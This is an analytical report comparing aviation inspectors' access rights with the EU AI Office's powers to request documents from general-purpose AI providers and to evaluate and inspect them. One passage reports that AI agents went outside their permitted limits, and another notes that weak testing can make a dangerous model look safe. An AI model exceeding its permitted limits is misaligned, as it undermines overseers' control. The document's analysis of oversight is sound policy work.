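# Aviation inspectors' access rights and the EU AI Office's powers to obtain documents, evaluate models and gain access to them

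## What the two authorities supervise

Aviation authorities and the EU's AI Office both supervise companies that write part of their own safety rules. An aviation authority certifies and oversees operators, meaning airlines and other organisations that fly aircraft. In the EU this authority is usually a national body, and in the United States it is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop models such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini and place them on the EU market. Its powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can require a provider to hand over documents and give access to its models for evaluation. Aviation inspectors may also enter premises, check aircraft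 between flights and ride in the cockpit.

### Operators, certificates and safety management systems

An airline in the EU may not carry paying passengers until its aviation authority has issued it an air operator certificate. Under the EU's air operations rules, Regulation (EU) No 965/2012, the applicant must show that its aircraft are airworthy and that its organisation and management suit the scale of its planned flights. It also needs an operations manual, which sets out the procedures its crews will follow. The authority keeps inspecting the operator for as long as it holds the certificate, and can limit, suspend or revoke the certificate. The FAA certifies US carriers in a similar way.

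For most of aviation's history, inspectors checked aircraft, logbooks and pilots' licences against detailed rules that were the same for every airline. Such rules cannot cover every hazard that arises from one airline's routes, fleet and staffing. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, therefore made safety management systems (SMS) a worldwide requirement. Since 2013 the SMS requirements have been in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation. The FAA adopted an SMS rule for the larger US airlines in 2015 and extended it to charter operators and some others in 2024.

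A safety management system (SMS) consists of the arrangements an operator documents and follows to find hazards, control risks and check that the controls work. For example, flight data might show that aircraft often land too fast at one airport. Safety staff would estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Managers would then choose a control, such as a new approach procedure or extra simulator training, and the operator would monitor the data to see whether fast landings become rarer. One named executive, called the accountable manager in the EU, is accountable for the whole system.

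Inspection is much older than the SMS, but the SMS changed what inspectors had to look for. Two airlines can lawfully deal with the same hazard in different ways, so no common rule settles whether either has done enough. An inspector needs the operator's own written procedures as a standard and has to judge whether that standard is good enough. It is harder to find out whether crews and mechanics follow the procedures, which nobody can learn from the manual, because an operator can write excellent procedures and then neglect them on a busy day.

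### General-purpose AI models with systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Products that use such a model, such as chatbots, are AI systems, and the AI Act has separate rules for them. The duties for models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider that builds its model into its own public chatbot has also placed the model on the market, even if it never sells the model separately, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

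A small group of these models carries extra duties because of "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold the Commission is reviewing. The Commission's rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose at all is a hundred times lower, at 10^23. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives both figures and sets out the provider's duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. The harms of concern include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control over the model and harmful manipulation, as Help Net Security's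 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports.

Article 53 of the Act applies to providers of all general-purpose models. In the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- inform the companies that build the model into their products about its capabilities and limits;
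- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect their models and the physical infrastructure they run on against cyberattack.

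Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a provider must run, the level of danger at which it has to stop or the safeguards it must use. The provider decides these itself, much as an operator does in its safety management system.

### What safety frameworks and Model Reports contain

A provider's safety framework is its written rules for assessing severe risks from its models and for deciding which safeguards they require. The obligation to have one comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Article 55 does not mention such a document. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Providers can show compliance with Articles 53 and 55 by adhering to it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

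Commitment 1 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a signatory to create, implement and update a framework. In it, the provider describes its processes for assessing and mitigating risk. The provider also defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of dangerous capability or risk, and explains why it would find the risk at each tier acceptable or unacceptable. It outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models might reach tiers that none of them has reached yet. It also sets trigger points during a model's life, such as a certain amount of training computation, at which staff run extra, lighter tests.

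The framework must also name who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: risk oversight (supervising), risk ownership (taking the decisions and carrying the risk), risk support and monitoring (advising and keeping watch), and risk assurance (checking that the processes are adequate). According to the study, these arrangements reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. An airline inspector would recognise them, since an operator has an accountable manager, a safety manager and internal auditors.

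In a Model Report, a signatory tells the AI Office how it assessed and mitigated the risks of one model, whereas its framework covers the whole company. The *Safety and Security Chapter* requires the signatory to describe the model and how it was developed, and to give the reasons for releasing it, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report must also contain the results of the risk assessment, an account of how testers ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that readers can interpret the scores. The signatory must include any reports by independent outside evaluators, or justify not using any.

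The provider sends the AI Office the framework within five business days of adopting it. The Model Report is due by the time the model reaches the market, although a provider acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report. The provider normally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the chapter in 2025 as the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. But the chapter specifies processes and documents, and the provider decides where to set the tiers.

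### Who has signed

The signatories include most of the large Western developers. As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It is in the same position as the others for the duties in Article 55, but it has to prove by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

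Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed the Code. It announced in 2025 that it would not sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. It did sign a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, which the European Commission lists separately and which does not concern safety frameworks. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and none of them is on the September list.

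A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the duties. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The company has not committed to producing a framework or a Model Report in the Code's format, so the AI Office must first work out what the company's documents should contain.

### Dates and powers

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the year between as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. One company can therefore have a newer model under full supervision and an older one that does not yet have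 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU.

Three articles carry the main powers:

- Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
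- Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, the AI Office may evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, when that information is insufficient or when it investigates systemic risk.
- Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

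Before any of these steps, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the three articles provides for an on-site inspection.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter concerns representatives of providers from outside the EU), but it leaves out Article 55. On this wording, the Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Otherwise it can restrict or recall the model, which is a heavier measure, or impose a fine. A simple request is therefore harder to use against a provider that neglects its own framework than against one that has no copyright policy.

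### Three questions about any safety document

An inspector of either kind can put three questions to a company's safety rules:

1. Does the required document exist?
2. Is it adequate?
3. Does the company follow it?

An airline's de-icing procedure illustrates this. In freezing weather, ground crews spray the wings with a fluid that keeps new ice from forming for a limited period, called the holdover time. EU rules require operators to have a de-icing procedure, and an inspector can confirm that it exists by opening the operations manual. Judging whether the procedure is adequate takes expertise, because the holdover tables have to match the fluids used at the airports the airline serves, and the captain needs clear instructions for when a queue at the runway uses up the holdover time. To find out whether captains actually go back for a second spraying when forty aircraft are waiting, the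 inspector would compare spraying and take-off times over a winter, or observe from the cockpit in freezing weather.

Suppose a provider's framework says that staff will test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks at set points in training, and that nobody will give it wider access to the company's computers until the results are in. The AI Office can confirm that this commitment exists by reading the framework. Whether it is adequate depends on how far apart the tests are and how hard the testers try to bring out the model's full abilities, since a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. To check whether staff keep the commitment, an official would want the test dates, the version of the model tested each time, and records of who widened its access and when. Talking to the engineers would also help.

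The Code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter*, they must examine whether the framework is adequate and whether they have adhered to it, including any instances of non-adherence and the reasons. But here the company answers the third question about itself. Aviation authorities inspect airlines even though airlines also audit themselves. Three civil-society groups, supported by members of the European Parliament and researchers, pressed this point in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, evaluation results. The letter's signatories campaign for stricter enforcement,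 but their description fits the text of the Code. Outside evaluators, where a provider uses them, mostly test the model, and a sound test result reveals little about whether staff waited for that result before proceeding.

### Certificates and the absence of a licence

A large flaw in the comparison is that an airline needs a certificate before it flies, whereas a model provider needs no licence before it releases a model. The provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report, but neither needs approval to release the model. Before an airline carries its first passenger, the aviation authority has examined its manual, met its managers and usually watched it fly. The AI Office might not study a model closely until millions of people are already using it.

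The difference also affects who has to act. An applicant for a certificate must convince the authority and loses money while the decision is delayed. Once a model is on the market, the Commission must justify each request, evaluation or restriction, and the provider loses nothing by delay. Article 55 does require the provider to comply, and non-signatories must demonstrate how they do so, but their models remain on sale in the meantime.

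How far the Act's duties extend to unreleased models that a company is still testing is also open to argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, yet Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. By contrast, even a prototype aircraft needs official permission to fly.

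The nearest aviation counterpart to a model provider is an operator that flies on a declaration. In the EU, a company that carries its own executives in a business jet, for instance, can start flying once it declares to the authority that it meets the rules. Neither it nor a model provider needs approval to start, but from then on the operator must give the authority's inspectors access to its facilities, aircraft and records.

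## Deciding when to inspect, and with what staff

Annex II to Regulation (EU) No 965/2012, *Authority Requirements for Air Operations*, requires an aviation authority to plan its inspections in advance, both for operators that hold a certificate and for those that fly on a declaration. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement. It allows the AI Office to monitor providers and describes several events that can prompt it to act, but lets the Office decide when to inspect.

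### The 24-month cycle

Under point ARO.GEN.300 of the Annex, an authority checks operators through audits, which examine a whole area of the company's work, such as crew training, and inspections, which are shorter checks of specific items. Some inspections must be ramp inspections, in which inspectors check an aircraft and its crew between flights, and some must be unannounced. The authority decides how much to check based on the results of earlier visits and its safety priorities.

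Point ARO.GEN.305 limits the planning cycle for a certified operator to 24 months. Within each cycle, the authority carries out its audits and inspections and meets the accountable manager. It must record when each visit is due and when it takes place, so a missed audit shows up in its own files.

The authority may shorten the cycle if there is evidence that the operator's safety performance has fallen. It may extend the cycle to 36 months if, over the previous 24 months,

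- the operator has shown that it identifies hazards and manages the risks effectively;
- it has shown full control over all changes to its organisation and operations;
- the authority has issued no level 1 findings, the grade for significant breaches that lower safety or seriously endanger flights;
- the operator has completed every corrective action on time.

The authority can extend the cycle further, to 48 months, only if it has approved the operator's system for continuously reporting its own safety performance and compliance. Operators that fly on a declaration have no fixed cycle, but the authority must still draw up a programme for them that reflects their risks.

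These are the provisions as they stood in January 2020. *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2026), a compilation by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, includes later amendments. One of them, Regulation 2023/203 on information security, added point (g) to ARO.GEN.300, according to a 2025 correcting regulation on the Polish legal database Inforlex (2025).

The United Kingdom kept this system when it left the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes guidance on running it. *AMC2 ARO.GEN.305(b) Oversight programme* recommends that every certified operator have an inspector specifically assigned to it. A large airline should have several, one of whom takes overall responsibility. According to *AMC1 ARO.GEN.305(c) Oversight programme*, planners should also consider the hazards the operator has identified through its own safety management system. For example, if an airline's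 risk register lists icing at two northern airports as a serious hazard, the authority has a reason to visit those airports in winter.

### A two-year programme for a mid-sized airline

This example uses an invented airline with 40 aircraft, a main base, a smaller second base and contractors that handle its aircraft at other airports. The cycle starts in January. The visits and numbers below are illustrative because the regulation leaves both to the authority.

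| Month | Activity | Announced? | Inspector-days on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Audit of the safety management system | Yes | 9 |
| 7 | Audit of flight procedures and duty-time records | Yes | 8 |
| 10 | Night visit to the operations control centre | No | 2 |
| 12 | Meeting with the accountable manager | Yes | 1 |
| 13 | Audit of ground handling and de-icing at two airports | Yes | 6 |
| 17 | Audit of crew training, including simulator sessions | Yes | 6 |
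| 21 | Visit to the second base | No | 2 |
| 24 | Meeting with the accountable manager | Yes | 1 |
| Throughout | Ten ramp inspections | No | 10 |
| Throughout | Eight flights with an inspector in the cockpit | Some | 8 |

The de-icing audit falls in month 13 because that month is January. In July, inspectors could read the procedure and interview the people who use it, but they could not watch crews de-ice an aircraft.

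Suppose inspectors find in the month 3 audit that safety staff analyse fast landings every month but nobody checks whether the remedies work. The authority issues a level 2 finding, the grade for breaches that could lower safety, and initially gives the airline up to three months to correct the fault. The inspectors can then check whether the airline has corrected it when they audit flight procedures in month 7. If they find the same fault and the landing data have worsened, the authority can bring the next round of audits forward.

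The programme also determines how many inspectors the authority needs. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Annex II* (2016) recommends calculating this from the number and length of audits and inspections, including time for preparation, reports and follow-up. The authority then subtracts time for training, administration and absences from its inspectors' working time and keeps a reserve for unforeseen events.

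The table adds up to 53 inspector-days on site. If each audit day needs two more days of office work and every other day needs one, the total is 135. An inspector with 130 days a year for oversight has 260 in a two-year cycle, so this airline takes up about half of one inspector's time, not counting applications for anything new, such as another aircraft type. With twenty similar airlines, the authority would need at least ten inspectors, and it can use this calculation to justify them to its finance ministry. It can also cite the regulation, which requires a "sufficient number of personnel".

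### Monitoring under the AI Act

The AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities, which supervise most AI systems, and the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls this a hybrid model. Article 89 allows the Commission's AI Office to take the necessary actions to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to a code of practice. The Act does not require the Office to examine any provider, within 24 months or at any other time.

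Signatories have recurring deadlines for reassessing their frameworks and updating their Model Reports. The AI Office therefore receives documents regularly, but it has no obligation to check them regularly against what the companies do.

The Office could adopt a programme of its own, such as a yearly review of each provider's documents, which Article 89 is broad enough to allow. Model evaluations are harder to schedule, because the Office needs one of the two grounds in Article 92 and must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. An aviation authority can audit an airline without suspecting a problem or consulting a board of other governments.

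Before the Office's powers took effect, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described two ways it could use them. It could routinely send information requests to all signatories, which would expose gaps early, or it could wait for a specific failure. The Office has since done some of both. Mätzler reports that the first requests, in August 2026, included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, so other providers evidently received requests too. In September the German trade outlet etailment, citing a report by Heise, described formal requests to several companies after AI agents had gone outside their permitted limits. The Office would have to repeat the August requests before providers could expect regular checks.

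According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that sign the Code, while other companies can expect more information requests and more detailed questions. Aviation authorities also ease their oversight of operators they trust, but an airline has to earn its 36-month oversight cycle through two years of inspected performance, whereas an AI provider gets more trust just by signing. The Commission would have better grounds for that trust if it first checked whether the signatory had followed its own framework.

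### Alerts, complaints and incident reports

Aviation authorities inspect in response to events as well as on a schedule. They must collect and analyse safety information and act on urgent problems, so they would not have to wait for the next audit to inspect an airline that had three engine failures in a month. Such events matter more for the AI Office because it has no fixed inspection programme.

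The first kind of prompt is a qualified alert from the scientific panel under Article 90. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms, on 1 June 2026. The panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must state its reasons and the facts behind them. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

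*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before it gained its full powers. But the Commission announced the panel's members only in June 2026, about two months before that year ended. The panel depends on published research, its members' own tests and whatever the Commission obtains for it. Its experts may well notice a dangerous capability in a model on the market, but they are less likely to learn that a company skipped one of its own tests before release.

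Downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, can also lodge complaints. Article 89 requires them to describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why they suspect a breach. A company that makes a medical-records assistant might complain that the model's documentation leaves out a limitation that makes the assistant unreliable. Such a company can read the documentation and observe the model's behaviour, but it rarely knows about the provider's internal decisions.

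The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a dedicated channel for these complaints. A separate tool for the general public covers the AI systems the Office supervises, and a third channel takes whistleblower reports. A Commission official also told Soares (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026) that the Office would monitor market developments and concerns from national regulators and citizens.

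Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Code sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. These reports can show how a safeguard failed in practice, which a framework document cannot. But the Act defines a serious incident by actual harm, such as a death or damage to property. EU aviation law also requires reports of events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if everyone landed safely. Aviation authorities can therefore learn from near misses, while the AI Office may not hear of a failure until it has caused harm.

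### Staff, advisers and test facilities

According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a slightly different total of 71 for those two teams. A month earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

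The AI Office should get more staff, though probably not soon. Fortune (2026) reported that an expansion by 38 people was already under way. But Soares explains that the extra posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis expects about 40 to become available during 2027.

These numbers are well below what several critics of the Office have called for. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wrote in European Business Review that the two units should have over 200 staff by the end of 2025. They have about a third of that. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The whole Office has 145 people, but Pour Demain's number covers only the supervision of models, for which the nearest current figure is the 71 or 72 people in the two units. Some of them work on other parts of the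 Act.

Recruitment to senior posts has also been slow. The post of head of AI safety was vacant from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse took it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Office still had no lead scientific adviser then. According to the European Commission, it has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, to support its work on testing and evaluating models.

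Part of the difficulty is money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's €46.5 million in 2025 with the initial £100 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. At least two of the Office's staff had moved to the institute that year.

The Office can appoint outside experts for an evaluation, but Christoph considers the pool of people qualified to assess the most advanced models even thinner than the Office's own staff. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also provides some help by supporting the Commission department to which the Office belongs. According to etailment, the Commission told reporters in September that it was building its own secure test environments for advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. These environments would let officials run tests without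 relying on the provider's set-up, but the Office would still need people to design the tests and interpret the results.

### Whether a small office can supervise a few providers

A small office might be adequate because it has few companies to cover. The FAA employs several thousand safety inspectors, but they oversee repair stations, flight schools and individual pilots as well as airlines. The Code has 21 full signatories, and fewer than 21 companies develop models with systemic risk. Copies of a model version are also identical, unlike aircraft of the same type, which can have different faults, so one good evaluation can cover millions of users.

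Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that because only about 35 people work on enforcement, the Office should concentrate them on the few providers with the most capable models. This advice is sensible and resembles the way aviation authorities adapt their programmes to risk.

But the number of companies is a poor measure of the workload. EASA advises authorities to consider each operator's size, complexity, past findings and maturity of safety management, as well as the number of operators. A provider can release several models a year and change each one after release. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the threshold of 10^25 operations by June 2025. Some of these are now obsolete or not on sale in the EU, but others have followed.

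Training computation may also become a worse guide to which models deserve attention. If developers get more capability from less computation, a model below the threshold may be as dangerous as one above it, and the Office will have more models to consider. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) asks how the Office will allocate its scarce resources and warns that a general sense of which models matter may no longer be enough to achieve the Act's goals.

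The Office's safety team also needs a wide range of expertise. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has 30 staff and concentrates on the risks of models that act autonomously, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Office's team is only slightly larger, but it also has to deal with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. A cybersecurity specialist cannot easily stand in for a biologist. The Office as a whole also enforces the rules for some AI systems, including those built on the same provider's model and those within very large online platforms.

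EASA's method of calculation gives a rough idea of how much the safety team could do. If there are 33 models, each with two Model Reports or updates a year, and three officials spend a week on each report or update, the work takes 990 working days a year, or about eight people at 130 days each. If an evaluation occupies five people for 60 working days, ten evaluations a year would need another 23 people. That would leave seven of the team's 38 people for management, incidents and other work. Evaluating all 33 models once a year would need 76 people, twice the present team.

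The assumptions are invented, and outside experts could do some of the work. Still, the estimate suggests that the Office has enough people to read what providers send and to evaluate a handful of the most capable models, if it chooses them well. It does not have enough to examine every model with systemic risk regularly, and the calculation includes no time for checking whether a company's staff follow its framework. If half of the roughly 40 new posts go to the safety team, the team could do eight or nine more evaluations a year, or spend some of that time comparing companies' records with their promises.

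## Entering premises, with and without notice

Inspectors often have to visit a company's workplaces to compare its records with its promises. An airline must let them in at any time. The AI Office may enter the European offices of a company that provides a chatbot, but no article of the AI Act allows it to do so to check whether the company is meeting its duties for the model behind the chatbot.

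### What an operator must open to inspectors

The duty to admit inspectors is in point ORO.GEN.140 of the EU's air operations rules. The CAA's *ORO.GEN.140 Access* gives the British version, which names the CAA as the authority. Inspectors may use the access only to determine whether the operator complies with aviation law, so they cannot use it to look for unpaid taxes. For that purpose, the duty is broad:

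- The operator must grant access "at any time". The rule mentions no notice period or office hours, so inspectors can arrive at a control centre at three in the morning.
- The duty covers facilities, aircraft, documents, records, data, procedures and any other material relevant to the regulated activity. An operator cannot withhold messages in a crew-scheduling app because the rule does not list them.
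- The duty also covers work that the operator contracts out. If another company de-ices the airline's aircraft, inspectors may look at that company's fluid tanks and training records.
- The operator must admit anyone the authority has authorised, which can include an outside specialist.

A second paragraph allows inspectors to board commercial air transport aircraft and stay on them during the flight. The commander can keep them out of the cockpit for safety reasons, but this exception does not cover the cabin.

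ORO.GEN.140 requires the operator to give inspectors access, but does not empower them to enter by force. Placing the duty on the operator helps when the work takes place abroad, where inspectors may have no official powers. If a Moroccan company handles a Spanish airline's aircraft in Marrakesh, the airline must obtain access for the Spanish inspector, normally through its contract with the company. If the company turns the inspector away, the airline is in breach of ORO.GEN.140.

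### Entry rights in the United States

US rules are similar. Section 119.59 of the federal aviation regulations allows the FAA to inspect or test an airline "at any time or place" to check whether it complies with the law, its certificate and its operations specifications, which set out the kinds of flying it may do. The airline must keep a current list at its main base of where each required record is and who is responsible for it, so inspectors who arrive without warning can find the files without waiting for a manager. The duty to produce records applies to the employees who keep them as well as to the airline.

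The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections and tests* requires every employee of a commuter or charter carrier to allow inspections, including during flights.

At larger airlines, an inspector who shows the captain an FAA credential called Form 110A must have "free and uninterrupted access" to the cockpit under section 121.548 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Aviation safety inspector's credentials*. The captain still has emergency authority to exclude anyone from the cockpit, as the FAA (2007) explained in a notice to its inspectors, and security directives may restrict access further. To let inspectors reach the aircraft, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Inspector Airport Access* requires airports, their tenants and aircraft operators to admit holders of the credential to secured areas.

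The law gives individual pilots more protection than it gives companies. Under the United States Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates*, the FAA may reinspect an aircraft at any time, but it must give a pilot a detailed and reasonable basis before re-examining them. An airline cannot demand such an explanation when inspectors arrive.

### What happens when an operator refuses

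An airline that turns inspectors away puts its certificate at risk. Under section 119.59, the FAA can suspend all or part of the certificate if the airline fails to produce a required record on request, and the agency does not have to prove that the record would have revealed anything dangerous.

The EU rule is slower. Under point ARO.GEN.350 of the *Authority Requirements for Air Operations*, the authority must issue a level 1 finding, the most serious grade, if an operator denies access to its facilities during normal operating hours and after two written requests. The authority must then act immediately to prohibit or limit the operator's activities, and may suspend or revoke its certificate. An operator that turns inspectors away at three in the morning has breached ORO.GEN.140, but ARO.GEN.350 doesn't automatically make the first refusal a level 1 finding. An airline could therefore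 gain a few days by refusing, although this would probably make the authority suspicious.

An airline without a certificate earns nothing, so few airlines would risk losing theirs by refusing an inspector entry, and the aviation authority rarely needs the police. A model provider has no certificate to lose, so the AI Office has to rely on fines and, where it may enter at all, on the help of national authorities.

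### Reasonable times, private homes and surprise visits

Aviation entry rights also have legal limits, which New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority has set out in a public policy. *Powers of Entry and Inspection* (Mortimer, 2025) explains that inspectors there may enter any "aviation place" at any reasonable time. The term covers aircraft, places from which they operate and ground where debris has fallen. Inspectors may bring equipment and other people, take photographs, require written or oral statements, and order that nobody disturb an object until they have examined it.

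Inspectors may not enter a home or a marae, a Māori communal meeting place, without the occupier's consent or a warrant. This matters because some small operators keep their aircraft or records at home. Inspectors must also be performing an official function, so they may not enter while off duty or for personal gain.

The policy makes notice the norm, because it helps operators prepare and reduces disruption to their business. Inspectors may consider a surprise visit if:

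- the operator might withhold or conceal information;
- a risk to safety or security needs prompt attention;
- they have already told the operator that they may return without notice;
- the operator might avoid the visit, or change its ordinary activities so that inspectors do not see a realistic picture.

The last reason applies even to an honest operator. An airline that expects inspectors on Tuesday will probably put an experienced dispatcher on shift and tidy up the paperwork, so the inspectors see its best work rather than an ordinary night. The AI Office would face the same difficulty if it wanted to know whether engineers wait for the results of a safety test before they widen a model's access to company computers.

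### No power to enter a model provider's premises

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act cover the supervision of model providers. They provide for information requests, model evaluations and corrective measures, but do not mention premises. The fines for model providers in Article 101 cover refusing information or access to the model, but not refusing entry.

The Office's best argument that it has an implied power to enter premises is Article 89, which allows it to take "the necessary actions" to monitor compliance. If a visit were the only way to find out whether a provider followed its safety framework, the Office could call the visit necessary. But such a general phrase is a weak basis for entering private property. In *Hoechst*, a competition case from 1989, the Court of Justice held that public authorities need a legal basis and grounds laid down by law to intervene in a company's private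 sphere.

Article 94 is also evidence against an implied inspection power. It gives model providers the procedural rights, such as the right to be heard, in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. It does not apply Article 14 of that regulation, which contains the inspection powers. When lawmakers spelled out the Office's inspection powers in July 2026, they again did so only for AI systems.

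A provider can still invite officials in. Such a visit could be useful, particularly during a structured dialogue, but the provider would choose the date, the rooms and the people the officials met.

### Which companies Article 75a covers

The inspection power for AI systems is in Article 75a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act. It covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1). The European Commission's *Article 75* lists two groups of these systems.

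The first group consists of AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same corporate group. A developer's own chatbot is one example. Exceptions include systems related to products covered by certain EU safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The second group consists of AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

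If a German software company builds a chatbot on someone else's model, national authorities supervise the chatbot. The model's developer may have much more influence on how safely the chatbot behaves, but the chatbot does not give the Office grounds to inspect the developer under Article 75a. A developer that offers a model but no product of its own could therefore be outside Article 75a altogether.

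### What officials may do during an inspection

Article 75a allows officials to enter a company's business premises, land or property in the Union. They may examine books and data on any medium, take copies, ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. They may also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires, for example to prevent anyone from removing files overnight.

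The article takes other powers from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which national authorities normally use to check products such as toys and electrical goods. Article 14(4) of the consolidated text (European Union, 2024) lists the minimum powers these authorities must have. They include the power to inspect sites unannounced, enter any premises or vehicle that a company uses for its business, and buy products under a false identity.

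Some of the borrowed powers are wider than those in Article 75a. Article 14(4), for instance, does not mention the location of the premises. But under recital 33 of the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office may not use a general power to avoid the limits lawmakers set on a related specific one, so it cannot use Article 14(4) to claim a right of entry in California. It also could not easily enter the home of an engineer who works remotely, because Article 75a covers only the business premises or property of the company concerned.

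The power also doesn't clearly extend to the office of a foreign company's authorised representative. The AI Act's definition of "operator" includes such representatives (reproduced beside the text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*), but Article 75(1) gives the Office competence only over providers and certain deployers (companies that use an AI system). A company with no staff in Europe could therefore argue that the Office has no premises to inspect.

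### Arriving without warning

Article 14(4) expressly mentions unannounced inspections, and the wording of Article 75a is compatible with them. The Office must inform the national authority before an inspection, but it has to tell the company the purpose only "when conducting" the inspection, so officials could wait until they arrive to explain it.

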